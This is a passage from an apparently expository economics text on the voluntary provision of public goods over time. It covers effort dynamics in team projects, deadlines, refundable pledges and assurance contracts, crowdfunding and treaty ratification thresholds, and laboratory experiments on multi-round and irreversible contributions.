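
a = √(2rV/(2n−1))

To find the effort earlier on, compare how the two sides of the first equation change with q. The left side grows by rΠ′, or ra, per unit of progress, and the right side by (2n−1) × a × a′. Effort therefore rises by a′ = r/(2n−1) with each unit of progress. Counting back from completion, it falls by that amount per missing unit until it reaches zero. The players can complete the project only if they start before that point, which means that

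rQ² < 2V(2n−1)

For a single player, the condition is rQ² < 2V. A planner who directed everyone would value progress at its worth to the whole group, so a = nΠ′, and the same steps give rQ² < 2Vn². Georgiadis and Powell write the equilibrium condition with (2n−1)/n in place of 2n−1, which is correct only if V is the players' combined reward.

Here are the results for V = 10 and r = 0.1:

| | Each player's effort just before completion | Fall in effort per missing unit | Largest project |
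|---|---|---|---|
| One player alone | 1.41 | 0.100 | 14.1 |
| Two players, equilibrium | 0.82 | 0.033 | 24.5 |
| Two players, planner | 1.41 | 0.050 | 28.3 |
| Ten players, equilibrium | 0.32 | 0.005 | 61.6 |
| Ten players, planner | 1.41 | 0.010 | 141.4 |

Two players can complete a project of 20 units, but one player alone cannot. In equilibrium, each player's effort rises from 0.15 per year at the start to 0.82 at the end. They finish after about 25 years, and the project is worth 0.34 to each at the start. If a planner set their efforts, each player's effort would rise from 0.41 to 1.41, they would finish in about 12 years, and each would gain 0.86.

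Effort rises because the players work throughout the project but receive nothing until it is complete, and they discount the reward less as completion nears. More impatient players therefore work harder near completion and less hard when it is far off. If r doubles to 0.2, each of the two players' final effort rises from 0.82 to 1.15, but the largest project they can complete shrinks from 24.5 units to 17.3.

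Players could do better if they could punish each other. *Project design with limited commitment and teams* (Georgiadis, Lippman and Tang, 2014) describes equilibria in which the players work harder than this and drop back to the lower effort as soon as the total falls behind schedule. Because everyone notices a shortfall at once, the players can even reach the planner's outcome. Georgiadis and Powell exclude these equilibria because they work only when progress is perfectly predictable.

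### Whether anyone starts

A player who expected his partner never to contribute would not start a project that needs more than 14.1 units. Both players giving nothing is therefore a Nash equilibrium when the project needs between 14.1 and 24.5 units. Georgiadis and Powell count this as a Markov perfect equilibrium too, but they check only that neither player would want to work when the total is zero. Bowen, Georgiadis and Lambert (2019), in *Collective Choice in Dynamic Public Good Provision*, prove that two players have exactly one Markov perfect equilibrium for each project size if the game's value to each player changes smoothly with progress.

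A player would start the 20-unit project even if his partner were idle, because the partner would not stay idle near the end. With 14.1 units missing, either player would be willing to finish alone, and the other would help because the first bit of effort is almost no burden. Reaching that point is worth about 1.8 to a player, just enough to make him supply the first 5.9 units by himself. His partner, who also gains from faster progress, would join him. Real partners might not reason this far ahead, and each might then wait for the other.

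Much of a team's advantage over a lone player also comes from the quadratic costs, which make it cheaper to divide the work among several people. *Dynamic contribution to a Public Good with Constant Returns to Scale Technology* (Rouillon 2017, labelled work in progress) assumes that every unit costs the same and that each person can work only so fast. A large enough group then completes only projects that cost less than V, as in Admati and Perry's game with nearly linear costs. Effort still rises towards the end, but each player gains no more than if he had paid for the whole project himself on the first day, so encouragement by itself does not overcome free riding.

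The sharp limit on project size also comes partly from the assumptions. In Georgiadis (2015), *Projects and Team Dynamics*, luck as well as effort moves the project forwards or back. Rouillon points out that players in that model always do some work, however far they are from finishing, because a run of good luck could bring completion within reach.

### Why larger teams start fast and finish slowly

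Adding players has two opposite effects. Each player can leave the work to more people, but he also has more people to encourage, since every unit he supplies brings all of them closer to the stage when they work hard. Encouragement matters more early in a project, when there is a lot of future effort to influence, but free riding dominates near the end because little of that effort remains.

With the numbers in the table, a member of a team of ten works harder than a member of a team of two when more than about 17.5 units are missing. With 20 units missing, effort per member is 0.22 in the team of ten and 0.15 in the team of two. With 5 units missing, the efforts are 0.30 and 0.65.

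In this comparison each player receives 10 whatever the size of the team, as with a public good. If the team instead shares a fixed prize of 20, two players get 10 each and ten players get 2 each. The team of ten still progresses faster than the pair when more than about 13 units remain, but slower once fewer remain. It can complete a project of up to 27.6 units, only a little more than the pair's 24.5.

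Yildirim reached the same conclusion about early and late contributions in his model with private costs. He also found that larger projects attract larger groups, though groups that rely on voluntary contributions tend to be smaller than would be best for society. He reports that data on open-source software projects partly support his findings.

### Deadlines and hidden progress

A deadline can recover much of what players lose by free riding. *Deadlines and infrequent monitoring in the dynamic provision of public goods* (Georgiadis, 2017) adds a date after which the players receive nothing. Suppose the two players with the 20-unit project must finish in 12.3 years, the time a planner would take. By the paper's formulas, their efforts start at 0.53 and rise to 1.19. Each gains 0.83, compared with 0.34 without a deadline and 0.86 under the planner.

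The small remaining loss comes from what Georgiadis calls frontloading. The work is done most efficiently when effort grows at the interest rate, from 0.41 to 1.41 in this case. But a player who sees that his partner responds to progress has a reason to do more at the start, so that his partner will do more later. Both players do this, so the work is done less efficiently than it could be.

If the players cannot see the total before the deadline, they have no reason to work early to influence each other. Each spreads his share over time in the least burdensome way, and with the deadline at 12.3 years the planner's outcome is an equilibrium. A player who did less than his share would lose the whole reward, because nobody would notice in time to make up the difference. Hiding progress in effect turns the project back into a one-shot game, and one round is enough to reach the planner's outcome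 when the good gives no benefit before completion.

Giving nothing is also an equilibrium, as it is in the one-shot game. A player who expected nothing from his partner would have to bear a cost of 8.3 for a reward of 2.9, both in present value. Players who watch the total can at least see whether their partner has begun.

A deadline is also hard to enforce. If the project is nearly complete when the date arrives, all the players would rather extend the deadline than lose their reward. Georgiadis suggests that they instead agree on when to check their progress. They check the total at 12.3 years and then not again for a long time. They collect the reward only once they have seen that the project is complete, so a player who lets it fall short at the first check has to wait until the second. The first check then works like a deadline that nobody has to enforce, but this assumes that the players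 can avoid checking at other times or telling each other about their progress.

### When nobody knows how much is needed

In many projects, the players do not know how much effort completion will take. Külpmann (2025), in *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines*, studies teams that face this uncertainty with a deadline, cannot see each other's effort, and learn only whether they have succeeded yet. The outcome depends on whether the next unit of effort becomes more or less likely to complete the project as unsuccessful effort builds up.

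If people are searching a hundred drawers for a lost document, each empty drawer raises the chance that the next one holds it, so past work encourages them, as in the models with a known threshold. If they are looking for a cure that may be very hard to find, each failure suggests that much more work may be needed, so past work discourages them. If failure does not change the chance that the next attempt will succeed, past work has no effect.

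In all three cases, effort rises just before the deadline, and the team's total effort to date never exceeds what would be best for the team. The encouragement in Kessing's and Yildirim's models therefore depends on the players knowing fairly well how much work remains.

### A target that moves

The completion point has been fixed so far, but in many projects a manager can change it. Georgiadis, Lippman and Tang show that she will want to raise it as the work advances. They mention reports that Steve Jobs kept changing the requirements for Apple's first iPod while his engineers were building it.

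Suppose that a project of size Q is worth Q. The manager receives half, and two workers share the other half equally. A larger project takes longer. At the start, a manager with r = 0.1 would choose a size of 4.9. But by the time the workers get that far, they are working much faster than at the start, so adding a feature would cause less delay than it seemed to when she made the plan. If nothing binds her to the plan, she keeps going until the project reaches 6.7.

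The workers foresee this and work less hard from the first day because the end is further away. The manager's profit, valued at the start, falls from 0.69 to 0.64. She would do better to let the workers choose the size. They would choose 3.75, smaller than she would like, but her profit would be 0.66. The workers would also stick to their choice, because a larger project would mean more effort for them as well as a longer wait for the reward. The extra work becomes more burdensome as they speed up, which cancels out the effect that tempts the manager.

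In general, the manager should keep the decision only if she can commit to a target far enough ahead. This is easier in construction, where requirements are fairly standard, than in designing a new product. The workers in this model have identical costs and rewards, so they never disagree about when to stop.

### Who decides when the players differ

Bowen and colleagues study two players with different costs or stakes and no manager. They define the efficient player as the one with the lower cost of effort relative to his stake. He works harder at every stage, and the difference in effort grows as the project advances. As a result, he gains less than his partner in proportion to his stake, and he prefers a smaller project.

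The players' preferred project sizes also diverge as they work. The efficient player does a growing share of the remaining work, so the size he would choose shrinks over time, while the size his partner would choose grows. If one of them has the right to decide and can commit to a size, he sets his preferred size at the start.

Without commitment, the formal right to decide when the project ends matters less. If the efficient player has it, he ends the project even earlier than he would have chosen at the start. If his partner has it, or if both must agree, the project can end at any size between those the two players would have chosen at the start. In practice, the efficient player still decides when the project ends, because his partner can refuse to declare it complete but cannot make him go on working, and would not want to carry on for long alone.

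Bowen and colleagues use this to explain why large countries dominate trade talks that formally require everyone's consent. They cite a Nigerian newspaper's complaint that the Uruguay Round, the world trade negotiations that ended in 1994, served "the rich and powerful". They also note that larger countries generally ratified a later agreement on customs procedures sooner than smaller ones, which suggests to them that larger countries wanted to finish earlier. The timing is weak evidence, because large countries also have more officials to prepare the laws.

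The model offers an argument for requiring unanimity. The best project size for the two players together lies between the sizes they would each choose. If the efficient player decides alone, the project is too small. If both must agree, the best size is one of the possible outcomes. If the players can pay each other, they can reach the best size no matter who has the right to decide.

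## Pledges that bind only if the target is met

Contributing in small steps makes up for the lack of a contract. In many campaigns, though, a third party such as a bank, a website or the town treasurer can hold the money. If the third party returns it whenever the total falls short, the three players can fund the 12-chip project with one pledge of 4 chips each, which they could never do in a single round without refunds.

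People use the word "pledge" for four different arrangements. A player may announce that he will give 4 chips, which leaves the one-shot game unchanged because nothing holds him to it. He may put the chips into the account permanently, as in most of the games so far. He may hand them to a collector who returns them if the total stays below 12. Or he may bind himself to contribute on condition that the others have bound themselves too, which can work even for a good that has no target.

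### What a refund changes

Suppose a collector in the running example starts the project only if 12 chips come in, and otherwise returns every chip. Here are one player's earnings, in cents, with and without this rule:

| Others' total (chips) | He gives nothing, payments sunk | He gives nothing, payments refundable | He fills the gap, under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| 8 | 100 | 60 | 90 |
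| 10 | 110 | 60 | 110 |
| 12 | 130 | 130 | no gap |

When payments are sunk, a player who withholds his 4 chips still earns 40 cents from the 8 chips the others gave. Under the refund rule, those 8 chips are returned, and he has only his own 60 cents. So to complete the project he would give all 6 of his chips, and up to V, or 7, if he had them, compared with at most 2 when payments are sunk. The condition for completing a project in one round therefore loosens from n × b/(1−λ) ≥ X* to nV ≥ X*, which every worthwhile project meets.

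The refund protects contributors: one who gives 4 chips when nobody else gives anything now earns 60 cents instead of 40. More importantly, it stops free riders from benefiting from a half-built project. If a sponsor repaid the contributors when the total fell short but left the unfinished project standing, contributors would still be protected, but a player who gave nothing while the others gave 8 chips would again earn 100 cents instead of 90, and the fair plan would collapse. The collector therefore has to be able to stop the project, which is possible with money in a shelter fund but not with hours that volunteers have already worked.

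The bottom row shows that players can still gain by free-riding despite the refund. If the other two players each pledge all 6 of their chips, the third earns 130 cents without contributing. The two contributors have no reason to back out, since they earn 70 cents each instead of 60. Each player would prefer to be the third, and may hold back in the hope that the others will cover his share. It also remains an equilibrium for everyone to give nothing, because no player would supply 12 chips alone.

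Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates the two problems using the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A townsman who helps build it ends up with 900 if the others help too, and loses 100 if they don't. If they build it without him, he gets 950. The mayor can offer an assurance contract, which promises that work will begin only when enough people turn up. This removes the risk of losing 100, but the townsman still gets more by staying home if the others build the dike. If the mayor instead makes the work conditional on everyone in town taking part, anyone who stays home gets nothing. Full participation then becomes an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because a single refusal stops the work and the town floods.

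### Taking turns with pledges

Admati and Perry's subscription game keeps the forced turns of their contribution game, but the players make binding pledges and pay only when the pledges cover the project's cost. Two players who each valued a 12-unit project at 10 never started it when payments were sunk and costs were nearly linear, but they can finish it in the second round with pledges.

With exactly linear costs and δ = 0.9, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 pledges 5.79 and player 2 pledges the remaining 6.21, which leaves player 2 with a gain of 3.79. If player 2 instead pledged only 5.79 and left the last 0.42 to player 1, he would gain 4.21 a round later. That is worth 0.9 × 4.21 = 3.79 today, so he gains nothing by delaying.

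The finished project produces a surplus of 8. Because nobody has paid yet, all of it remains to be divided until the project is complete, and a pledge only determines each player's share. If payments are sunk, the first player has already lost his money when his partner decides.

The project only has to cost less than it is worth to the two players together, which here is 20. Under sunk payments, they could not complete a project costing 19.50 even in the quick equilibrium. With pledges, player 1 can promise 9.74 and player 2 can promise 9.76, and each gains about a quarter of a unit.

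Samejima combines the two games. Payments during the turns are sunk, but before the first turn a player may promise a sum that is due only when it completes the project. Compte and Jehiel's unequal partners valued a 12-unit project at 9 and 11, and the keener one paid 11 and gained nothing. Suppose only he can make such a promise and his partner moves first. He promises the last 3 units, and his partner immediately pays the other 9, so the keener player gains 8 and his partner gains nothing.

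His promise reverses their positions. Because he will owe 3 on completion, finishing is worth only 8 to him but 9 to his partner, so his partner now has more to lose by waiting. If both can make promises, both gain, but the second mover gains more.

### A collector with very little power

The collector in Bagnoli and Lipman's *Provision of Public Goods* (1989) has almost none of a government's powers. He buys a streetlight if the contributions cover its cost and otherwise sends the money back. He can't tax anyone or set anyone's share, and the result holds whether he keeps any excess or returns it.

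Suppose the light costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours. Any division of the cost in which neither pays more than 0.6 is a Nash equilibrium. Both giving nothing is another, because neither would pay 1 alone. Bagnoli and Lipman rule this one out with two assumptions. The first is that nobody pledges 0.6 or more, since a slightly smaller pledge is never worse and sometimes better. The second is that each neighbour allows for a small chance that the other will pledge something by mistake. If the other always pledges less than 0.6, a pledge below 0.4 can never buy the light. A pledge of 0.5 might, and it is refunded if it doesn't, so it is better than pledging nothing.

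The argument extends to larger groups. Raising a pledge in a failing campaign costs a player more only if the others would, by mistake, have met the target without the increase. That takes more mistakes than the cases in which his increase is needed to meet the target, so it is much less likely. Therefore, if the light is worth more than it costs, every equilibrium that survives provides it. The possible divisions of the cost are exactly those in the core.

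Bagnoli and Lipman assume that the neighbours know each other's valuations. They report that small doubts change little, but a neighbour who is quite unsure may pledge less and risk losing the light. Their argument also requires that a neighbour lose nothing by pledging if the campaign fails. This no longer holds if people have to walk to the town hall to sign up. Tabarrok points out that someone who expects the campaign to fail will then stay at home, and his absence helps to make it fail.

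The collector may also have his own interests. Barbieri and Malueg (2019) model a collector who chooses the threshold and keeps any amount raised above it.

Tabarrok's remedy for pessimism is the dominant assurance contract, in which an entrepreneur asks each person for a fixed sum and, if too few accept, pays a bonus to those who did. In the running example, he might ask all three players for 4 chips each and promise one chip to everyone who accepted if anybody refuses. By accepting, a player gains 3 chips' worth if the others accept too, and the one-chip bonus if either refuses. So he accepts whatever he expects the others to do, and the entrepreneur never has to pay the bonus.

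A profit-seeking entrepreneur would charge almost the full value of the project, though Tabarrok expects competition to push the price down towards an equal share of the cost. The guarantee weakens when valuations are private. In Tabarrok's example, valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the good costs nothing to produce. The most profitable contract then requires about half the people to accept, and it succeeds only half the time, although everyone would gain from having the good.

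### Promises that depend on other promises

A conditional promise can work without a target, whereas a refund needs one so that the collector knows when to return the money. For example, each of Schelling's two donors could sign a paper committing him to give a million dollars if the other has signed the same paper, and neither would need to pay in instalments.

Such promises can easily become circular. In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that each advertise televisions at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The paper's model avoids this problem by letting each player's commitment depend on the other's commitment rather than on the other's final action.

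In one example, a divorcing couple faces a prisoners' dilemma, and each spouse can hire a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, while a tough lawyer is always aggressive. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than any alternative, including going without a lawyer, and if both spouses hire one, they cooperate. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer only makes the other side aggressive too.

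Their main theorem covers every two-person game with finitely many strategies. With a suitable set of commitments to choose from, the players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what he could secure against a hostile opponent. The folk theorem gives patient players in a repeated game an equally wide range of outcomes, but here they play only once. Either player may also play the original game without committing.

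The theorem assumes that the commitments are binding and that each can respond to the other. If a client can overrule his lawyer at the last moment, the couple is back in the prisoners' dilemma. Kalai and colleagues also leave open the case of more than two players, partly because it is unclear which promises each player's commitment should be able to depend on. The commitments let two players trust each other to carry out a plan, but the players must first agree on it. In the construction behind the theorem, unless both name exactly the same plan, each falls back on the strategy that holds down the other's payoff.

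### Crowdfunding and treaties

Kickstarter, a website on which people back new products and creative work, applies the rule of the subscription game on a large scale, charging backers only if a campaign reaches its goal. But most backers are also ordering something for themselves, and Tabarrok notes that free riding disappears if only contributors can use the good. Successful campaigns for gadgets are therefore little evidence of whether such pledges would pay for parks or clean air.

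Coordination remains a problem, and Deb, Öry and Williams (2024), in *Aiming for the Goal*, study how a single donor can help. In their model, investors want the rewards, while the donor wants the campaign to succeed, and the investors do not know how much he values success. His contributions cost him money, so they are credible evidence that he cares, and they encourage the investors to join. Everyone benefits on average when he can signal during the campaign, although he and the investors prefer different equilibria. They also calibrated the model to Kickstarter to estimate the value of this signalling. The estimate depends on the model being right, because it compares real campaigns with hypothetical ones.

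Backers may also be kinder than the simplest theory assumes. Dai and Zhang (2019), in *Prosocial Goal Pursuit in Crowdfunding*, followed 28,591 Kickstarter projects at half-hour intervals and found evidence that backers want to help, apart from any interest in the product or its chances of success. If so, some of these campaigns succeed for reasons unrelated to the refund.

Some treaties contain a similar condition. The Kyoto Protocol, an agreement to limit greenhouse gases, could take effect only after 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States declined to ratify, Russia's ratification became decisive, and the treaty took effect in 2005. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, has a much stricter condition because all 44 states it names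 must ratify it. A single refusal can therefore block it, as in Tabarrok's example of the town that floods, and holdouts have kept it from taking effect.

Such a clause protects early signatories from being bound alone. It does not stop states from staying out once enough others have joined, like the player who earns 130 cents. No collector holds a deposit either, so a state that has ratified may still fail to do what it promised.

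Economists therefore look for something that would keep members in, and Karp (2018) reviews several possibilities. Patient countries may stay in a large environmental agreement if they believe that one departure would reduce it to a few members, though Karp doubts that such a reaction is always plausible. He also cites work by Kováč and Schmidt in which a departure delays a long-term agreement, and the loss from waiting is enough to support a large membership. Both mechanisms rely on future dealings, as Schelling's instalments did.

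### When each stage is a conditional pledge

A single conditional pledge works only if someone can make the players pay, or can hold their money and be trusted to return it if the target is missed. Small nonrefundable payments don't require such a person, but the players have to see the total and still have something to lose in later rounds. A group whose collector is weak or may not be trustworthy can combine conditional pledges with small payments.

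Suppose the collector in the running example asks for 6 chips per round. If a round brings in less, he returns that round's chips and ends the campaign. Each player gives 2 chips in each of two rounds and earns 90 cents. With sunk payments, a player was indifferent between giving the second instalment and withholding it. Now a player who withholds it earns only 70 cents, because the others get their second instalments back. The collector never holds more than 2 chips from each player, so a dishonest one could steal only half of what he could take if they pledged everything at once.

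Bagnoli and Lipman use the same structure for goods that come in several units. Suppose two neighbours each value a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7, and the first costs 1 while both together cost 2.3. In a single appeal that buys as many lights as the money allows, they can't end up with both, because one of them would have to give at least 1.15 and could cut that by 1 while losing only the second light, which he values at 0.7. With a separate round for each light, they can pay 0.65 each for the second, because holding back would save 0.65 but lose a light worth 0.7.

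The money raised at each stage has to buy a substantial amount of the good. If every extra dollar buys a little more of the good, a donor who withholds a dollar loses only his own small share of what it would have bought. Bagnoli and Lipman show that in that case a campaign with a limited number of rounds raises no more than the most eager donor would have spent alone. To raise more, donors would need both the stop-forever strategy and a campaign with no last round.

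The collector must be committed to ending the campaign, just as the players must be committed to their own threat to stop forever, because after a failed second round all three players would gain if he let them try again.

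## What people do in multi-round contribution experiments

In theory, players can finish a project in small steps, but it is almost always possible that nobody gives anything. To find out what people do, Duffy and colleagues had 240 people from two Pittsburgh universities play the 12-chip game for money. Each person played 15 games in groups of three, with the groups reshuffled at random after every game.

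Players in some sessions played one-round games, and those in others played four-round games, with the total shown after each round. In half of the sessions, the finished project paid each player 70 cents, which kept the 10-cent jump. In the other half it paid 60 cents, so there was no jump. Each of the four versions produced 300 group results.

| | One round, jump | Four rounds, jump | One round, no jump | Four rounds, no jump |
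|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chips per group, all 15 games | 3.02 | 6.51 | 2.65 | 5.16 |
| First five games | 4.44 | 8.43 | 4.23 | 7.24 |
| Last five games | 1.83 | 4.97 | 1.29 | 3.25 |
| Groups that reached 12 chips | 0 | 38 | 1 | 18 |
| Groups that reached at least 10 | 2 | 87 | 4 | 47 |

With the jump, the results seem to support Marx and Matthews. No group finished the project in the one-round game, while 38 groups, or 12.7 per cent, finished it in the four-round game. (The paper's table prints an average of 10.6 per cent, but its session counts add up to 38.) Every four-round session also had a higher average than every one-round session. Still, about seven in eight four-round groups failed to finish. Players in the four-round game earned a little over 70 cents on average, compared with 90 cents under the fair plan and 60 cents if nobody had contributed.

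The results without a jump are harder to reconcile with the theory. Without a jump, giving nothing is the only equilibrium for any number of rounds, yet groups again gave about twice as much in four rounds as in one. Moving from one round to four added 3.5 chips per group with the jump and 2.5 without it, a difference Duffy and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. The jump did make completion more common in the four-round games, where groups finished 38 projects with it and 18 without it.

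The jump should matter most in the last round, when a group is close enough to finish. Duffy and colleagues looked at groups with 9 to 11 chips after three rounds. Players in these groups then gave an average of 0.41 chips each with the jump and 0.38 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

They suggest two reasons players made so little use of the jump. To see its value in the first round, players have to reason back from the fourth, and earlier experiments offer little evidence that people can reason back more than one or two rounds. Players also have to believe that their partners have reasoned the same way and settled on the same plan.

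In every version, contributions fell as players gained experience. They would have risen if players had been slowly discovering the better equilibrium. In the last five games, four-round groups with a jump gave less than half of what the project needed.

### Four rounds without feedback

Schelling's account does not need a jump, so the results without one might support it. To test this, Duffy and colleagues had 60 new participants play the four-round game without a jump and without seeing the group's total until the end. These groups gave 4.15 chips on average, compared with 5.16 when players saw the total after each round and 2.65 when there was only one round.

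This result is hard to explain with either theory. Schelling's donors pay a little to see whether the other side pays too, but these players could not see whether anyone else had paid. In Marx and Matthews's plans, players stop as soon as the total falls short, which they cannot do without knowing the total. Without feedback, a four-round game is strategically the same as a one-round game. Yet players contributed significantly more over four rounds without feedback than in one round, and not clearly less than with feedback.

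However, the comparison has only four sessions on each side. About 60 per cent of the increase from one round to four appeared without feedback. The remaining 40 per cent, about one chip per group, may well be a real effect of feedback that the experiment was too small to establish.

Feedback changed who gave and when. In the four-round games without a jump, players who could see the total contributed 34 per cent of the time if the others had just given something, and 9 per cent of the time if they had not. Without feedback, the figures were 21 and 17 per cent. Seeing the total encouraged players in generous groups and discouraged players in stingy ones, and the two effects partly cancelled out in the average.

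Duffy and colleagues think mistakes may explain much of the increase. A player who intends to give nothing can only err by giving something, and has four times as many chances to do so in four rounds as in one. If each player mistakenly gave one chip in one round out of eight, a group of three would give on average about 0.4 chips in a one-round game and 1.5 over four rounds. That difference would account for most of the increase seen without feedback. In all the four-round versions, about 10 to 15 per cent of players gave something even when the others had just given nothing.

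Some of these gifts may have been deliberate attempts to restart cooperation, but that can't explain gifts nobody could see. Players may also have colluded tacitly, cooperating on an unspoken understanding. Duffy and colleagues also mention a reviewer's suggestion that feedback might matter more if players had 60 small chips instead of 6 large ones, since they could send each other finer signals.

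If mistakes are the main explanation, a fundraiser would raise more by asking four times than by asking once, whether or not he published the running total. But some of the extra money would come from donors who gave it by mistake.

### A bonus at the end of ten rounds

The jump had a larger effect in *Dynamic Contributions to a Public Project* (2018), an experiment with 130 students in Pennsylvania. Groups of five had ten rounds to raise 60 tokens, and each player began with 20 tokens worth 10 cents apiece. In some sessions, each contributed token paid every player 6 cents. In others, the first 20 tokens paid 4 cents each, the next 20 paid 6 and the last 20 paid 8. Some groups also received 30 cents per player for completing the project, in place of the usual return on the 60th token.

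The bonus was too small to make the project possible in a single round. With a constant return of 6 cents, the jump at completion is 24 cents and each token costs its giver a net 4 cents, so the critical contribution is 6 tokens per player, or 30 for the group. With the rising return, the jump is 22 cents, but a token given near the end costs only a net 2 cents, so the critical contribution is 11 tokens per player, or 55 for the group.

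With the bonus, just over a third of the groups completed the project when the return was constant, and almost half did when it was rising. Without the bonus, about a fifth did. A rising return made no significant difference on its own and helped only in combination with the bonus. One would expect this from the critical contributions, because the rising return nearly doubles the amount a single player would pay to finish.

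Players also responded when the project was close to completion. In the sessions with a bonus, 25 groups got close enough before the last round for one player to gain by contributing the whole remainder, and 23 of them finished. Groups that had raised so much were unusually generous, so some would probably have finished without a bonus. Even so, their completion rate was higher than in Duffy and colleagues' last round. One likely reason is that many of these groups had rounds left, so if everyone waited for someone else to supply the final tokens, they could see the result and try again.

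*Dynamic Contributions to a Public Project* lists other differences that may explain why its groups completed more projects. The groups were larger and had ten rounds instead of four, and each person played only four games instead of 15, so giving had less time to decline. Giving still declined, and completion was most common in the first game. The evidence for the bonus comes from only ten sessions divided among four versions, and simple tests comparing the versions game by game found little evidence of a difference. The experiment also had no one-round version, so it cannot show how much the extra rounds affected completion.

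Early gifts predicted success well. Only two groups completed the project without raising at least 20 tokens in the first three rounds, and both had the bonus and the rising return. Among groups with both advantages that did raise 20 tokens early, more than 60 per cent finished. But people who give early may be more generous throughout, so this does not show that a fundraiser should ask for more at the start.

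In *Building Rational Cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) split the stakes of a prisoners' dilemma between two plays with the same partner. Duffy and colleagues report that players cooperated more and earned more than in a single play, and that putting the smaller stake first helped. This fits Schelling's idea of testing a partner with little at stake better than it fits Marx and Matthews's fastest plans, perhaps because people in a laboratory do not know whether they can trust their partners.

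### Contributions that players can only raise

Schelling's donors cannot take back their instalments. To test whether this matters, experimenters have compared games in which players can only raise their contributions with games in which they can also lower them.

Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001), in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, used a method that Dorsey had introduced in *The voluntary contributions mechanism with real time revisions* (1992). Players adjust their contributions while a clock runs down, and only the amounts showing at the end count. Dorsey's results suggest that real-time adjustment raises giving, but he ran only real-time games and had to compare them with earlier one-round experiments.

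In Kurzban and colleagues' first experiment, 50 students played in groups of five for ten rounds of 90 seconds each. Each player received 50 tokens per round, and each token in the group account paid every member a third of a token. Everyone could see all five current contributions, updated five times a second. In half of the groups, players could move tokens in either direction until the round ended, so a generous early contribution did not commit them to anything. In the other half, they could add tokens one at a time but never take them back.

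Giving fell over the ten rounds when players could withdraw contributions and stayed fairly steady when they could not. This difference in trend was statistically significant, but the difference in average giving was not (p = 0.27), which is unsurprising with only five groups in each condition. The experiment therefore suggests that irreversible contributions slow the decline in cooperation, but it does not establish how much they increase total giving.

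Kurzban and colleagues think people are willing to give as long as others do not give much less. They cite a 1994 experiment by Chen and Komorita in which players made pledges before contributing. Contributions were as high as 73 per cent of what players had when a pledge bound everyone in the group to the same amount, but were 36 per cent when it bound only the person who made it.

A player who sees a very large contribution may decide to free-ride on it. In a second experiment, with 100 students, some players therefore saw only the lowest current contribution in their group, and others saw only the highest. A player who sees the lowest contribution knows that everyone has given at least that much, and if contributions can only rise, nobody can withdraw it. He can add one token to see whether the minimum rises, with very little risk. Most players were willing to contribute as much as the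 lowest contributor or slightly more.

### Taking from the common stock

Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, ran a larger test of reversibility with 129 students at the California Institute of Technology and Columbia University. The public good was a stock that lasted from round to round and had no completion point. In every round, each player received 20 units in a three-member group or 16 in a five-member group, and could keep them or add them to the stock. A stock of g units paid each player 4√g per round, so each further unit added less than the one before. After each round the experimenters rolled a die, and the game continued with a probability of three-quarters, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.75.

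Players could only add to the stock in the irreversible version, but in the reversible version each could also withdraw up to an equal share of it.

In the Markov perfect equilibrium, where behaviour depends only on the size of the stock, the stock grows larger if contributions are irreversible. If nobody can withdraw anything, it settles at 64. At that size, one more unit brings each player about 0.25 per round, and the game lasts four rounds on average, so the unit just repays its giver. If players can withdraw, the group of three takes the extra unit out again in the next round. Its giver gets one round of benefit and a third of the unit back, so he stops contributing when the stock is only about 7.

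The prediction reverses if players can use threats. A group with a reversible stock can agree to build it up and to withdraw almost everything if anyone defaults. With these numbers, this threat could let three players sustain a stock of 520, close to the 576 that would be best for them. If the stock is irreversible, players can only threaten to stop adding to it, so they can never follow the best plan exactly.

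The students' behaviour was much closer to the Markov prediction:

| | Reversible, three players | Reversible, five players | Irreversible, three players | Irreversible, five players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median stock around round 10 | 16 | 26 | 306 | 350 |
| Markov prediction for round 10 | 7 | 6 | 44 | 42 |
| Best possible by round 10 | 576 | 800 | 576 | 800 |

In both versions, players contributed far more than predicted in the first rounds. They soon took most of it back if they could withdraw it. In the irreversible version, the early contributions stayed in the stock and players kept adding to it, so it reached roughly half of the best possible level. Groups in this version built more in the last five of their ten games than in the first five, whereas Duffy and colleagues found a decline.

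The Markov equilibrium does not explain why irreversible stocks grew to seven or eight times the predicted size. For a given stock, players gave more if the group's average contribution had been high in the round before, and less if contributions had been very unequal. Battaglini and colleagues classified 79 per cent of players in the irreversible version as conditional cooperators, people who give more when others have given more, but only 27 per cent in the reversible version. They say they have no good explanation for the gap.

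They also tested directly whether players looked beyond the current stock. New participants played a one-round version of the reversible game, in which the payoffs included what the stock would have been worth in later Markov play. At intermediate stocks, the new participants invested about as much as players in the long game had. At some very low and some high stocks, players in the long game invested more, perhaps to encourage or reward each other.

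These results do not necessarily contradict Lockwood and Thomas, whose players cooperate more when they can undo some of what they have done, because the experiment allowed a different kind of reversal. A country in their model can rebuild only its own missiles, whereas a player in the experiment could withdraw units that others had contributed. Reversibility therefore let free riders take from others as well as letting cooperators punish free riders. This makes the experiment a good guide to a shared fund from which every member can draw, but a much weaker guide to agreements in which each side can reverse only its own concessions.

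### Who can see whom

Choi, Gale and Kariv studied a threshold good to which players made irreversible contributions over several rounds. Duffy and colleagues report that giving was again higher than in a one-round version. *Network Architecture, Salience and Coordination* (2008), a follow-up by Choi, Gale and colleagues with Palfrey, changed what each player could see.

Three players each have one token, which they can contribute in any of three rounds. If at least two players contribute, each player receives the value of two tokens, plus any token they kept. Otherwise, contributors get nothing for their tokens. If players can't see each other's contributions, the game is equivalent to a one-round game, and all three keeping their tokens is an equilibrium.

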